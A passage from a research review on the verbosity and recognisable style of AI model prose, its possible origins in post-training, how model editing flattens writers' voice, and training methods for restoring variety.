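Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to longer answers. Borisov and colleagues also ran 14 models with reasoning on and off, or at different settings. In nine of the pairs, the YapIndex changed by fewer than 10 characters. With reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2's visible answers became much shorter (from 426 to 215), while Qwen Plus's became much longer (from 267 to 800). Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code and knew of no direct measurement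 of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

YapBench defines a sufficient answer strictly. If someone asks for the freezing point of water in Celsius, it counts "32 °F" as excess, though some readers would welcome it. It also tests models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to its product, so the app's answers may be longer or shorter than the test suggests. And because YapBench compares finished models, it can't show which stage of training produced the extra text.

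### Growth on hard questions

The increase in output is much clearer on difficult questions. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, recorded the average number of output tokens per question for models released up to April 2025. One of the tests it used, GPQA Diamond, consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Release | Tokens per GPQA question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 216 | 31% |
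| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 565 | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 797 | 67% |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 200 | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 591 | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | February 2025 | 13,013 | 77% |

Output length roughly doubled each year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that, across all the models, Epoch estimated yearly growth of about 2.2 times for those without separate reasoning and 5 times for reasoning models.

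These figures are poor evidence of length bias, because accuracy also rose and the extra tokens probably include useful reasoning. The figures also count the reasoning trace together with the answer. Newer reasoning models don't always produce more tokens. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, OpenAI's o3 averaged 3,219 tokens and solved 98%, while the earlier o1 averaged 4,133 and solved 95%.

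### Shortening answers without penalising detail

A length penalty is the most direct remedy, but it penalises necessary and redundant explanations alike. Correcting the reward model is more selective in principle. One method, length residualisation, estimates how a reward model's scores rise with length and subtracts that effect. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which the method raised the average score of 33 reward models on RewardBench by 3.11 points.

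Subtracting the whole length trend from a reward model's scores can penalize useful detail. Suppose the scores rise by 0.5 points for every extra 100 tokens, and 0.3 of that reflects useful detail. Subtracting the full 0.5 leaves a thorough answer's score 0.3 points too low for every extra 100 tokens. The correction appears to have worked because the scores no longer correlate with length, but the language model learns to leave out explanations that readers wanted. To avoid this, a developer has to estimate how much of the trend reflects useful detail.

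Developers can also teach a model brevity by training it on concise examples. DatologyAI selected data to be concise and correct, then used it to train small models that answer questions about images. Its 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 30 tokens per answer and was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 1,284 tokens and 70.4% for the similarly sized Qwen3.5-4B. DatologyAI sells this kind of data selection, and the test included few open-ended requests, where length bias is hardest to judge.

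The two models' answer lengths overlapped by only 2.2%, so DatologyAI couldn't compare them at equal length, a problem that also affects AlpacaEval. It also compared concise models with reasoning models in eight areas of ability. Although the test was designed to show the value of brevity, the longer, reasoned answers were more accurate in four areas for models with 2 billion parameters and in one area for models with 4 billion.

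## The recognisable style of assistant models

People recognise an assistant's prose by how its sentences are written as well as by its length. Researchers have compared several of its habits with human writing and found some of the largest differences in grammatical features that few readers could name. The origin of these habits is less certain, because most comparisons treat post-training as a single step.

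### Grammar and vocabulary

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) made an unusually well-matched comparison of human and model writing. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers. They gave the first passage to six models, prompted each to write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the second passage on 66 features from the linguist Douglas Biber's work. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts remained in the main collection.

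These are the largest differences they highlight for GPT-4o. Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large.

| Feature | Example | Rate relative to humans | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "*Leaning on the rail*, she waved" | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| "That" clause as subject | "*That he left* surprised us" | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| Nominalisation | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 | 1.23 |
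| Phrasal coordination | "clear and concise" | 1.9 | 0.81 |

The assistant versions of Llama 3 showed the same tendency, while the Llama 3 base models stayed close to the human rates. Larger models did not write more like humans than smaller ones did. The assistants wrote dense, noun-heavy prose even when continuing informal speech.

A classifier given only these features identified the correct source, out of seven, for 66% of passages. Most of its errors were between two sizes of the same model, and it misclassified only 4.2% of the models' passages as human writing.

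Vocabulary differed even more. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages. The base models' most overused words look more like accidents. For example, Llama 3 8B overused "Deborah" largely because one document repeated the name 308 times.

Assistants also reuse whole phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use a wider range of words and phrases than models do. It counted "one of the most" 2,787 times in its larger collection of model text and 870 times in the human one, though these counts also depend on the size of each collection.

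### Contrasts and groups of three

Many readers now associate "This is not a course. It is a journey" with AI. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) counted this construction and related ones, such as "not only X but Y", in human texts and in the output of three Claude models. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Genre | Human | Claude | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 0.03 |
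| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 0.37 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 0.28 |
| Narrative fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.38 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Encyclopedic prose | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.05 |

Claude used the formula about twice as often as human speakers did in oratory, and about a fifth as often as people did in informal answers. Boggia says neither result would remain statistically significant after correcting for the seven tests run. The human speeches, essays and stories also date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

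The detector's errors may matter more than the p-values. When Boggia checked an Italian version by hand, 82% of its hits in model text were real, but only 17% in human text, because people often write "not" and "but" without correcting themselves. If the English version has the same error rates, the real figures for oratory are about 27 for Claude and 3 for people, and the gap in informal answers nearly disappears (1.1 against 1.4). The formula could then be a much stronger mark of AI oratory than it appears in the table.

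Groups of three, such as "clear, concise and compelling", are another common complaint, but the evidence that models overuse them is weak. The closest measure in Reinhart and colleagues' study is phrasal coordination, which also counts words joined in pairs, so GPT-4o's high rate doesn't show a preference for threes.

### The same names in every story

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. On average, a model gave its most common name to 21–23% of its named characters, even when the prompt told it to avoid clichés. Under ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time, the rate expected if the model chose among only 14 equally common names.

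Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common character names in all four languages. In a comparison with civil registries, Leo also topped the list in France, but it accounted for 16.6% of the models' characters and only 0.7% of French births. In the four model families where this could be tested, reasoning before writing left the concentration of names about the same or slightly higher.

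Registries are an imperfect standard because novelists don't pick each name as often as parents do. Stories by many human writers given the same prompts would be a better standard, since every story had to include the same kind of picture cues. Even so, it would be surprising if a fifth of those writers' characters shared one name.

### Prose that is hard to read

Complaints about the style have shifted from clichés such as "tapestry", which are easy to understand, to the hard-to-follow sentences that some recent models write. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for features that earlier psychological experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading. These include stacked nouns ("reader-patience budget"), nouns turned into verbs ("calendar it"), rare word pairs, and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living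 one ("this asymmetry bites").

The study compared human writing with conversations, coding sessions and school essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier. All nine used rare word pairs, and inanimate subjects with lively verbs, more often than people did. The human essays were 2,934 high-scoring papers by American students in grades 6 to 12, and adult writers might have been closer to the models.

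Clark and colleagues also translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. The frontier models' text lost many of its difficult features. Translation might remove some of these features from any distinctive writing, but text from the Llama models and the Olmo 3 base model changed little, so translation alone doesn't explain the result.

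The study didn't measure how well anyone understood the text, so it shows that models use features associated with difficulty, but not how much difficulty those features cause. The trend is also reversible. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and the gap was clearly larger than the uncertainty in eight of them.

These findings fit poorly with typicality bias as a general explanation of AI prose. Raters who favour predictable text should push a model away from rare word pairs. Either that pressure is weak in current training, or something else outweighs it.

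### The evidence that post-training is responsible

The evidence that post-training causes this style comes mainly from comparisons between base models and assistants. Reinhart and colleagues found that base models use stylistic features at human-like rates while assistants depart widely from them, and they conclude that the style comes from instruction tuning rather than the base model's training texts. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) similarly argues that further training flattens the style of a model that could once imitate many kinds of writer.

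*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) studied 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to take on different authors' voices. It attributes the decline to overfitting during alignment, though successive commercial models usually differ in other ways too.

"Instruction tuning" in these studies means everything Meta or OpenAI did after training the base model. Llama 3's assistants went through both SFT and preference tuning, so comparing them with the base model can't show which of the two caused a difference. The evidence is better for formatting, because the experiments on reward models showed that a biased reward can make a language model write more bold text and lists. Nobody has shown that a biased reward has the same effect on participial clauses.

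### A study that finds no difference

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that alignment training doesn't cause the "AI voice" at all. The study uses 24 probes, which are simple text searches for features such as em dashes, headers, numbered lists and the phrase "delve into". For each feature f, it calculates an amplification ratio:

$$AR(f) = \frac{\text{frequency of } f \text{ in the model's output}}{\text{frequency of } f \text{ in a sample of training text}}$$

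A ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as its training text does. Each model wrote 1,000 answers to 15 essay prompts, and Mahapatra averaged the ratios across features.

| Base model and its assistant | Base average | Assistant average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

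The average more than doubled in three of the four pairs, though none of the differences is statistically significant. Mahapatra takes the lack of significance as evidence that alignment training makes no difference, but a high p-value only means that the test couldn't rule out chance, and this test was very unlikely to. With 1,000 answers per model, the uncertainty apparently comes from enormous variation between the probes.

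The probe for headers alone accounts for more than 80% of the OLMo assistant's average score, because headers are almost absent from Dolma, the training text used as its baseline. Headers are about 800 times as common in the Pile, the baseline for most of the other models. Measured against the Pile, the OLMo assistant's ratio for headers would be about 2.6 instead of 2,097.

The one pair in which amplification fell after post-training has a similar problem. The Llama-3.1-8B base model used "delve into" at 178 times the baseline rate, but that is roughly a hundred uses at most, and a few documents stuck in a loop could produce that many. Without this phrase, the base model's average drops to about 5, while the assistant's is still at least 7. Amplification then appears to be higher after post-training in all four pairs.

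The pairs of base and assistant models aren't well matched either. Mahapatra compares version 0.3 of the Mistral base model with version 0.2 of the assistant. OLMo-2's assistants went through preference tuning, although the paper treats only the two Llama pairs as isolating RLHF. None of the 24 probes measures participial clauses or nominalisations, so even a convincing null result wouldn't contradict Reinhart and colleagues' main findings.

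Another result casts doubt on the averages as a measure of natural style. Mahapatra trained a small model with a strong reward for unpredictability, and its average of 0.78 was closer to 1 than that of any commercial model tested. But its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, had risen from 48 to 787, so it is unlikely to write English well.

Mahapatra makes a stronger case for what the paper calls context shift. People mostly ask assistants for explanations, and explanatory writing has more headers and lists than the mixture of code, emails and web pages in a training set. The base models in the table also exceeded their baselines when writing essays. Some of what readers call AI style is therefore probably the ordinary style of explanatory web pages. Reinhart and colleagues largely remove this effect by comparing each model's passage with the human continuation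 of the same text, and the assistants still stood out.

Base models may also have absorbed some assistant prose. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a recent base model only to plan and write books. The model still solved about half of a set of school mathematics problems posed as instructions. The researchers suspect that its original training included instruction-like data. If so, comparisons with recent base models understate how much of the assistant style comes from post-training.

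### The annotators' vocabulary

"Delve" became the best-known example of AI vocabulary after it spread through scientific writing. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in scientific abstracts between 2020 and 2024. One popular explanation is that companies hired annotators in African countries where such words are more common in formal English, and that the models learned to match their preferences.

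Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The assistant used "underscore" as a verb 29 times as often as the base model. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the human originals.

They then generated pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one with many of these words and one with few. They recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, and asked them which version they preferred. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of the assistant's words (p < 0.01).

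A preference this small could still matter. If a reward model learned it accurately and both versions started out equally likely, ideal training with β = 0.1 would produce the wordier version 72% of the time. That multiplies its odds by 2.6, far less than the 29-fold rise in "underscore". At β = 0.01, the odds would be multiplied by about 15,000. Raters' taste can therefore explain the vocabulary only if training optimised strongly for it or another stage also contributed.

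The experiment supports the general claim that raters slightly favour such words, but not the claim about regional English. It had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, and such a group might have chosen the same abstracts. Juzek and Ward also excluded abstracts containing the most notorious words, including "delve", because participants might have recognised those words as AI vocabulary.

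### Copying from other models

Synthetic training data is a good explanation for how a habit spreads between assistants, but not for how the first assistant acquired it. It also doesn't explain, on its own, why some habits become so dominant.

OLMo 3 often writes stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) searched the model's training data for 11 of the unusual words that recur in its stories. About 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, or less than 4%, contained any of them. The model could have learned the words from those stories, but it would rarely use them if it matched their frequency in the data.

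The paper suggests that alignment may lead models to prefer the safest stories in their training data, such as those about lighthouse keepers, which are unlikely to offend anyone. The data and preference tuning would then both be causes, but this is still a hypothesis. Retraining the model without the 3,053 stories would at least show whether they are necessary for the effect.

### Pressure to save words

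Clark and colleagues offer a different explanation for the hard-to-read style. RLVR rewards a correct answer whether or not anyone can follow it, and length limits may favour wording that packs more into each token. To test this, they trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions into sentences, with a penalty of λ per token. They counted both "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote" as correct.

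Saving one token should multiply the odds of the shorter version by e^(λ/β), according to the formula for the odds between two answers. With β = 0.04, that is a factor of 1.3 when λ is 0.01, and 12 when λ is 0.1. The trained models shifted towards shorter versions as λ increased. Without a KL penalty, they dropped the optional "that" more than 98% of the time at every λ above zero. They also dropped it in constructions that this training didn't include, such as "sure (that)", but only one of four less closely related constructions changed.

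The experiment shows that a length penalty can change grammar without anyone asking for it. It doesn't show that commercial developers created the current style this way, and dropping "that" is a much smaller change than writing "calendar it". In the Olmo 3 family, the difficult features increased from base to Instruct to Think, which fits the theory. But Instruct started from a version of Think, so this isn't the order in which the models were trained.

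### Do readers simply get tired of it?

The only problem with the prose may be that people have read too much of it. If "tapestry" appears independently in 23% of GPT-4o's passages, someone who reads ten of them has about a 93% chance of seeing it at least once. A rater who compares two answers never sees this repetition, so raters can prefer the answer with a given phrase every time, even if the phrase becomes tiresome to people who read many answers. Reinhart and colleagues note that many of the overused words are unremarkable in fiction and stand out only in other genres.

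Some evidence suggests that people like AI writing more when they don't recognise it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people who love a piece of AI-generated art think a human made it. One participant judged a poem human because it seemed "too perfect to be AI", while another thought a poem was by AI because it was "kind of generic". But liking a poem may instead lead people to think a human wrote it, and the poems that pass as human may lack the usual mannerisms.

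Other complaints don't depend on having seen the style before. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) collected the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for identifying text as AI-written. It lists 39 under quality, including "vague language", "promotional tone" and "a lot of words about not much", and only eight as circular, such as "LLM-like language". These figures count different reasons, not how often editors gave them, and someone who already suspects AI may look for faults. Still, an encyclopedia article that says little in many words is bad even for a reader who has never seen the style.

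The features that Clark and colleagues measured are also hard to read for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the limits of human memory. Exposure might even make them easier, because readers can get used to unfamiliar constructions. So although fatigue is a good explanation for the dislike of "tapestry" and "Elara", it does not explain complaints about empty or tangled sentences well.

### A model trained on novels

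If post-training creates the default style, a developer could avoid it by training a base model on books written by people. Zierstek and colleagues at Pageshift Entertainment trained Ministral 3 14B Base on about 6,000 public-domain books. They used Qwen models to summarise each book into plans at several levels of detail, then trained the new model to go from a request to a plan, and from the plan to the original text.

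The company announced that its model outperforms GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality. On first chapters written for 360 prompts, it beat GPT-5.5 on all seven of the company's tests and had the best score of the three models on four. Its clearest lead was in leaving a mystery open at the end of the chapter, which it did 32.2% of the time, compared with less than 8% for each of the other two. Claude did better at keeping the viewpoint consistent and making the opening situation clear.

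A language model extracted information about the plot from these chapters, and fixed rules, not human readers, decided whether each chapter passed. The tests cover goals, obstacles, exposition and other aspects of storytelling, so they don't measure whether the sentences sound less like an assistant's. The results suggest, however, that the model is less likely to explain everything at once, which is one part of the assistant style.

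The model also has trouble keeping to its own plans. On the company's scale, agreement between plan and text fell from 73.1% in the first chapter to 50.8% in the last one evaluated. Its training text also includes assistant prose, since plans written by Qwen make up 39% of it. Zierstek and colleagues deliberately trained the model until its output became highly predictable, and tests that score one chapter at a time can't show whether it has developed a new default style of its own.

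## What happens to a person's voice when a model edits it

Most evidence on assistant prose comes from comparing a model's writing with text by other people. Editing allows a more direct test of voice, because researchers can compare the edited version with the writer's own original. These tests show clear losses of voice, but most of them use fully trained assistants, so they provide little evidence about which training stage is responsible.

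### Trends in public writing

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) combined an observational study with experiments in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. They used more than 880,000 texts in all, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026. The observational study covers 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles from the site Patch and 80,238 computer science abstracts. For each month from January 2018, they measured how much the texts varied in writing complexity, a score built from several linguistic features. They also used a detector to estimate the share of texts written by AI.

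After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance in complexity began a sustained decline in all three collections. The estimated share of AI text also helped predict later changes in variance for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for Patch.

These trends are weak evidence that AI caused the decline. The variance among abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT. Variance at Patch dropped sharply right when ChatGPT launched, probably too soon for many contributors to have changed how they wrote. Sourati and colleagues suggest that editorial standards may have protected Patch from the later effect, but their test estimated too many quantities from too few months of data, so it could easily have missed a real link.

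Signs of an author's native language also began to fade before ChatGPT. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained classifiers to guess authors' native languages from abstracts of papers on language processing. The better classifier was right 73% of the time for papers up to 2015, but only 63% of the time for papers from 2023 to 2025. The only significant drop between consecutive periods was from the papers up to 2015 to those from 2016 to 2022, when neural machine translation was spreading. But accuracy fell by more than it had over the whole period when Utami and Sasano had recent language models rewrite the abstracts.

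### The same texts before and after rewriting

In their first experiment, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, using neutral prompts such as requests to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. They report that the variance in complexity fell by 21% to 50%, which is equivalent to a drop of 11% to 29% in standard deviation.

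Rewriting usually makes texts more alike in complexity, but the detailed results are less uniform than this range suggests. Across 12 combinations of model, request and type of text, the variance in complexity fell in 11, by 16% to 51%, though one of those falls could be due to chance. It rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

In a second experiment, Sourati and colleagues used texts by authors whose traits they knew, partly from psychological questionnaires. They trained classifiers to predict the traits from the original texts, then applied the same classifiers to rewritten versions. The table below gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy and have a maximum of 1. The last column gives the share of the classifiers' advantage over random guessing that was lost after rewriting.

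| Trait | Random guessing | Original text | Rewritten text | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 47% |
| Political affiliation | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 36% |

The originals revealed little to begin with, so the average fall of about six points was a large loss. Rewriting removed more than a third of the usable signal for every trait, and nearly all of it for age.

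The classifiers' new mistakes were also systematic. They more often classified the writers of rewritten texts as older, male or Democratic, and rated them lower on most measures of empathy. A rewritten text can therefore give a false impression of its author as well as a vaguer one.

Sourati and colleagues trace the loss to particular words that no longer predict a trait, but some of these examples are weak. The correlation between pronouns and extraversion became statistically insignificant, but it fell only from 0.064 to 0.055. The correlation between age and words about the future weakened more, from −0.09 to −0.04.

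Some writers may be glad to lose these traces. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that cues useful to a psychologist can also help someone discriminate against the writer or spy on them.

### Could readers adjust?

A classifier trained only on original texts may do badly on rewritten ones simply because they look unfamiliar. Chen and Chen (2026) tested this in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* by retraining classifiers on polished messages. If the information were still there in another form, the retrained classifiers should have recovered it.

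After Llama-3.1-8B polished a set of online comments, a toxicity classifier kept only 42% of its ability to rank them. Retraining recovered 39% of the lost ability, compared with 54% for politeness. In one comment, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", and no reader could reconstruct the original wording from the edited version.

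The loss depended on how much the model rewrote. Llama changed 36% of the words or word pieces, while Qwen3-14B changed 10% and preserved nearly all the social signals that Chen and Chen measured. Translating the messages into German and back changed 21% and preserved at least 89% of each signal, so ordinary paraphrasing doesn't explain the loss.

These tests concern the mood of a message, not lasting traits such as age, so they don't show how much of the loss that Sourati and colleagues report is permanent. Hiding anger makes hostile users harder for a moderator to find, but someone who asks for help with an angry email may want the anger hidden and may be better off for it.

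### Changes of meaning

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of these 55, 28 generated little or none of their text with it. The other 27 relied on it heavily, and the share of neutral essays among them was 68.9% higher than in the group without a model. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

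The experiment randomised access to the model, but people chose how much to use it. Those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, and would have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people given access with the 45 who weren't would have avoided this problem.

The model could still be part of the cause. Lake and colleagues found that an assistant usually presents both sides of a controversial question. That helps someone who wants advice, but not someone who is supposed to argue for their own view.

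Abdulhai and colleagues' editing experiment avoids self-selection because people and models revised the same drafts. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021 and then revised after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with requests ranging from a general revision to grammar corrections only.

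As measured by embeddings, the models changed the essays more than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. The students' changes were small and varied in direction. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

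One student concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, which the reason now contradicts.

The case for widespread changes of meaning rests on examples like this and on the embeddings, which respond to wording as well as meaning. The expert comments may also have caused some of the changes. Some comments concerned claims and evidence, so a model told to correct only grammar was also given suggestions for changing the content. But the comments can't explain everything, because the models shifted the essays' emotional language even more without them.

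Sourati and colleagues concluded that rewriting largely preserves meaning, because 87% of their rewritten texts had a similarity score above 0.95 with the original. The two findings are compatible. Reversing one clause can change a text's argument but would hardly lower the similarity score for the whole text, because the topic and nearly all the content stay the same.

### Does the wording of the request matter?

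Asking a model to "improve" a text might lead it to make the text more formal. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested this on 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of oral histories. Three models each received every story with three separate requests: to improve it, to simply rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. The table gives the average size of the change across 13 stylistic features, in standard deviations.

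| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, preserving voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |

Dropping the word "improve" made little difference on average. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third, but the choice of model mattered more. GPT-5.4 changed the stories less when asked to improve them than the other two models did when asked to preserve the voice.

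When asked simply to improve the text, all three models moved each of the 13 features in the same direction. They used fewer contractions, fewer first-person pronouns, longer words and more commas. In a story about a break-up, GPT-5.4 changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying". Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice roughly halved the increases in word length and emotional vocabulary, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%.

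Asking a model to preserve the writer's voice could also backfire. One writer described messaging a stranger who seemed unhappy. Given this instruction, Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and a passage about a kind of happiness that "settles over you softly".

van Nuenen also tried to match each rewritten story to its original by its style alone. With the plain request to improve, this worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's versions, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, against 0.3% by chance. The stories averaged only 244 words, and there were no versions by human editors for comparison. A professional editor might also remove many of the features that identify a writer, so the figures don't show that models are worse than people at this job.

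### Correcting the model's draft

People can also let the model write first and then restore their own style. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 81 participants on kinds of writing where personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apologies. Participants wrote some pieces alone. For others, they gave OpenAI's o4-mini the details and edited its draft until they were happy with it.

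A separate model compared the style of the texts. Editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations towards the participants' own writing, and more towards each participant's own style than towards other people's. But the edited texts were still 1.43 standard deviations closer to the model's writing than to what the participants had written alone. They were also more like one another than the texts people wrote unaided.

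The participants didn't notice this gap. On average, they rated the edited drafts just as representative of their style as their unaided writing. They may have missed traces of the model's style, or the measure may have picked up features that they didn't care about. The measure is informative but far from perfect. When Baumler and colleagues tested it on unaided texts, it picked out another text by the same person from 81 candidates 45% of the time.

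The edited drafts unsurprisingly resemble the originals. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on each draft but could change as little as they liked, and some changed very little. One person added British spellings and "to put it mildly!" to an apology, and its score from an AI detector fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Another lightly edited some wedding vows, and the score didn't change. The average result therefore reflects how much people chose to change, not how much they could have changed.

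Most participants were content with the compromise. In future, 58 of the 81 would prefer to edit a draft, 20 would rather write alone and 3 would use the draft as it was. Readers may also gain from a model's help. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) describes a pilot test in which readers found scientific passages more understandable and exciting after a language model had improved them. Voice matters less in a scientific paper than in a wedding vow, so an edit that improves a paper can make a vow worse.

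### How much can these studies attribute to preference tuning?

None of these studies of edited text compares an assistant with its base model, so they can't show how much of the change is due to RLHF. Sourati and colleagues blame both pre-training, which favours common patterns, and annotators' tastes, but they test neither. Abdulhai and colleagues mention RLHF only as a possible explanation. Van Nuenen says the experiment can't separate the effects of pre-training, instruction tuning and alignment.

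The best comparison involving human writers comes from an older experiment on writing with a model's suggestions. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 writers, who wrote 100 essays alone, 100 with the base model GPT-3 and 100 with text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. The writers accepted about 70% of both models' suggestions. The average score for overlap between essays' main points was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with text-davinci-003. Only the increase with text-davinci-003 was statistically significant.

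The extra similarity came from the text that text-davinci-003 supplied, while the writers' own sentences stayed as varied as before. This is good evidence that something in the later model's training made the essays more alike. But the effect was small, and RLHF wasn't the only difference between the models, because InstructGPT training also includes supervised fine-tuning. Neither model edited a finished text in the experiment.

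Newer evidence on style has a similar limit. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their assistant versions continue the same human-written openings. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. Part of the gap came from different prompt formats, but in three model pairs given the same prompt, the assistant's rate was still 31 to 90 percentage points higher.

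Anand and colleagues attribute the change to post-training as a whole, not to preference tuning in particular. The change could come from the instruction data, the preference training, safety policies or formatting conventions, and their comparison can't separate these causes.

A direct test would be to give the same human drafts and editing request to two copies of Olmo 3, one saved after SFT and the other after preference tuning. The test could also include the base model if its prompt contained a few examples of edited text. If the preference-tuned copy removed more of the writers' voices than the SFT copy, the difference would be due to preference tuning, though Olmo 3 uses DPO for that stage, not RLHF.

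## Ways to restore variety and voice

Developers who want more varied answers can change the preference data, the training objective, or how they sample from the trained model. Correcting a reward model or penalising length changes which answers score well, while the methods in this section mostly address cases where several answers deserve a high score. Personal voice is a separate problem, because answers can differ widely and still all sound like an assistant.

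### Training on rarer good answers

In ordinary DPO, a developer often has the model write several answers to a prompt, then trains it to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the training formula but chooses the pairs differently. The method puts answers with scores near the top in one group and those near the bottom in another, then trains the model to prefer the rarest answer in the top group to the most common answer in the bottom group. A setting called ρ sets each group's width as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest scores.

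Suppose four jokes score 0.90, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.25, and the model tells the first and third far more often than the other two. Ordinary DPO would favour the 0.90 joke over the 0.25 joke, which makes a common joke more common. With ρ = 20%, the new method favours the 0.85 joke over the 0.30 joke, so the preferred joke is rarer but slightly lower in quality.

In their first test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked models 10,000 times for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they later trained, gave the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The table shows the number of distinct values as a share of correctly formatted answers, averaged over the three attributes. In the last two rows, the model kept generating new answers during training.

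| Model | Distinct values | Correctly formatted | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% | 0.140 |
| Llama before training | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Llama after ordinary DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| Llama after diverse DPO | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

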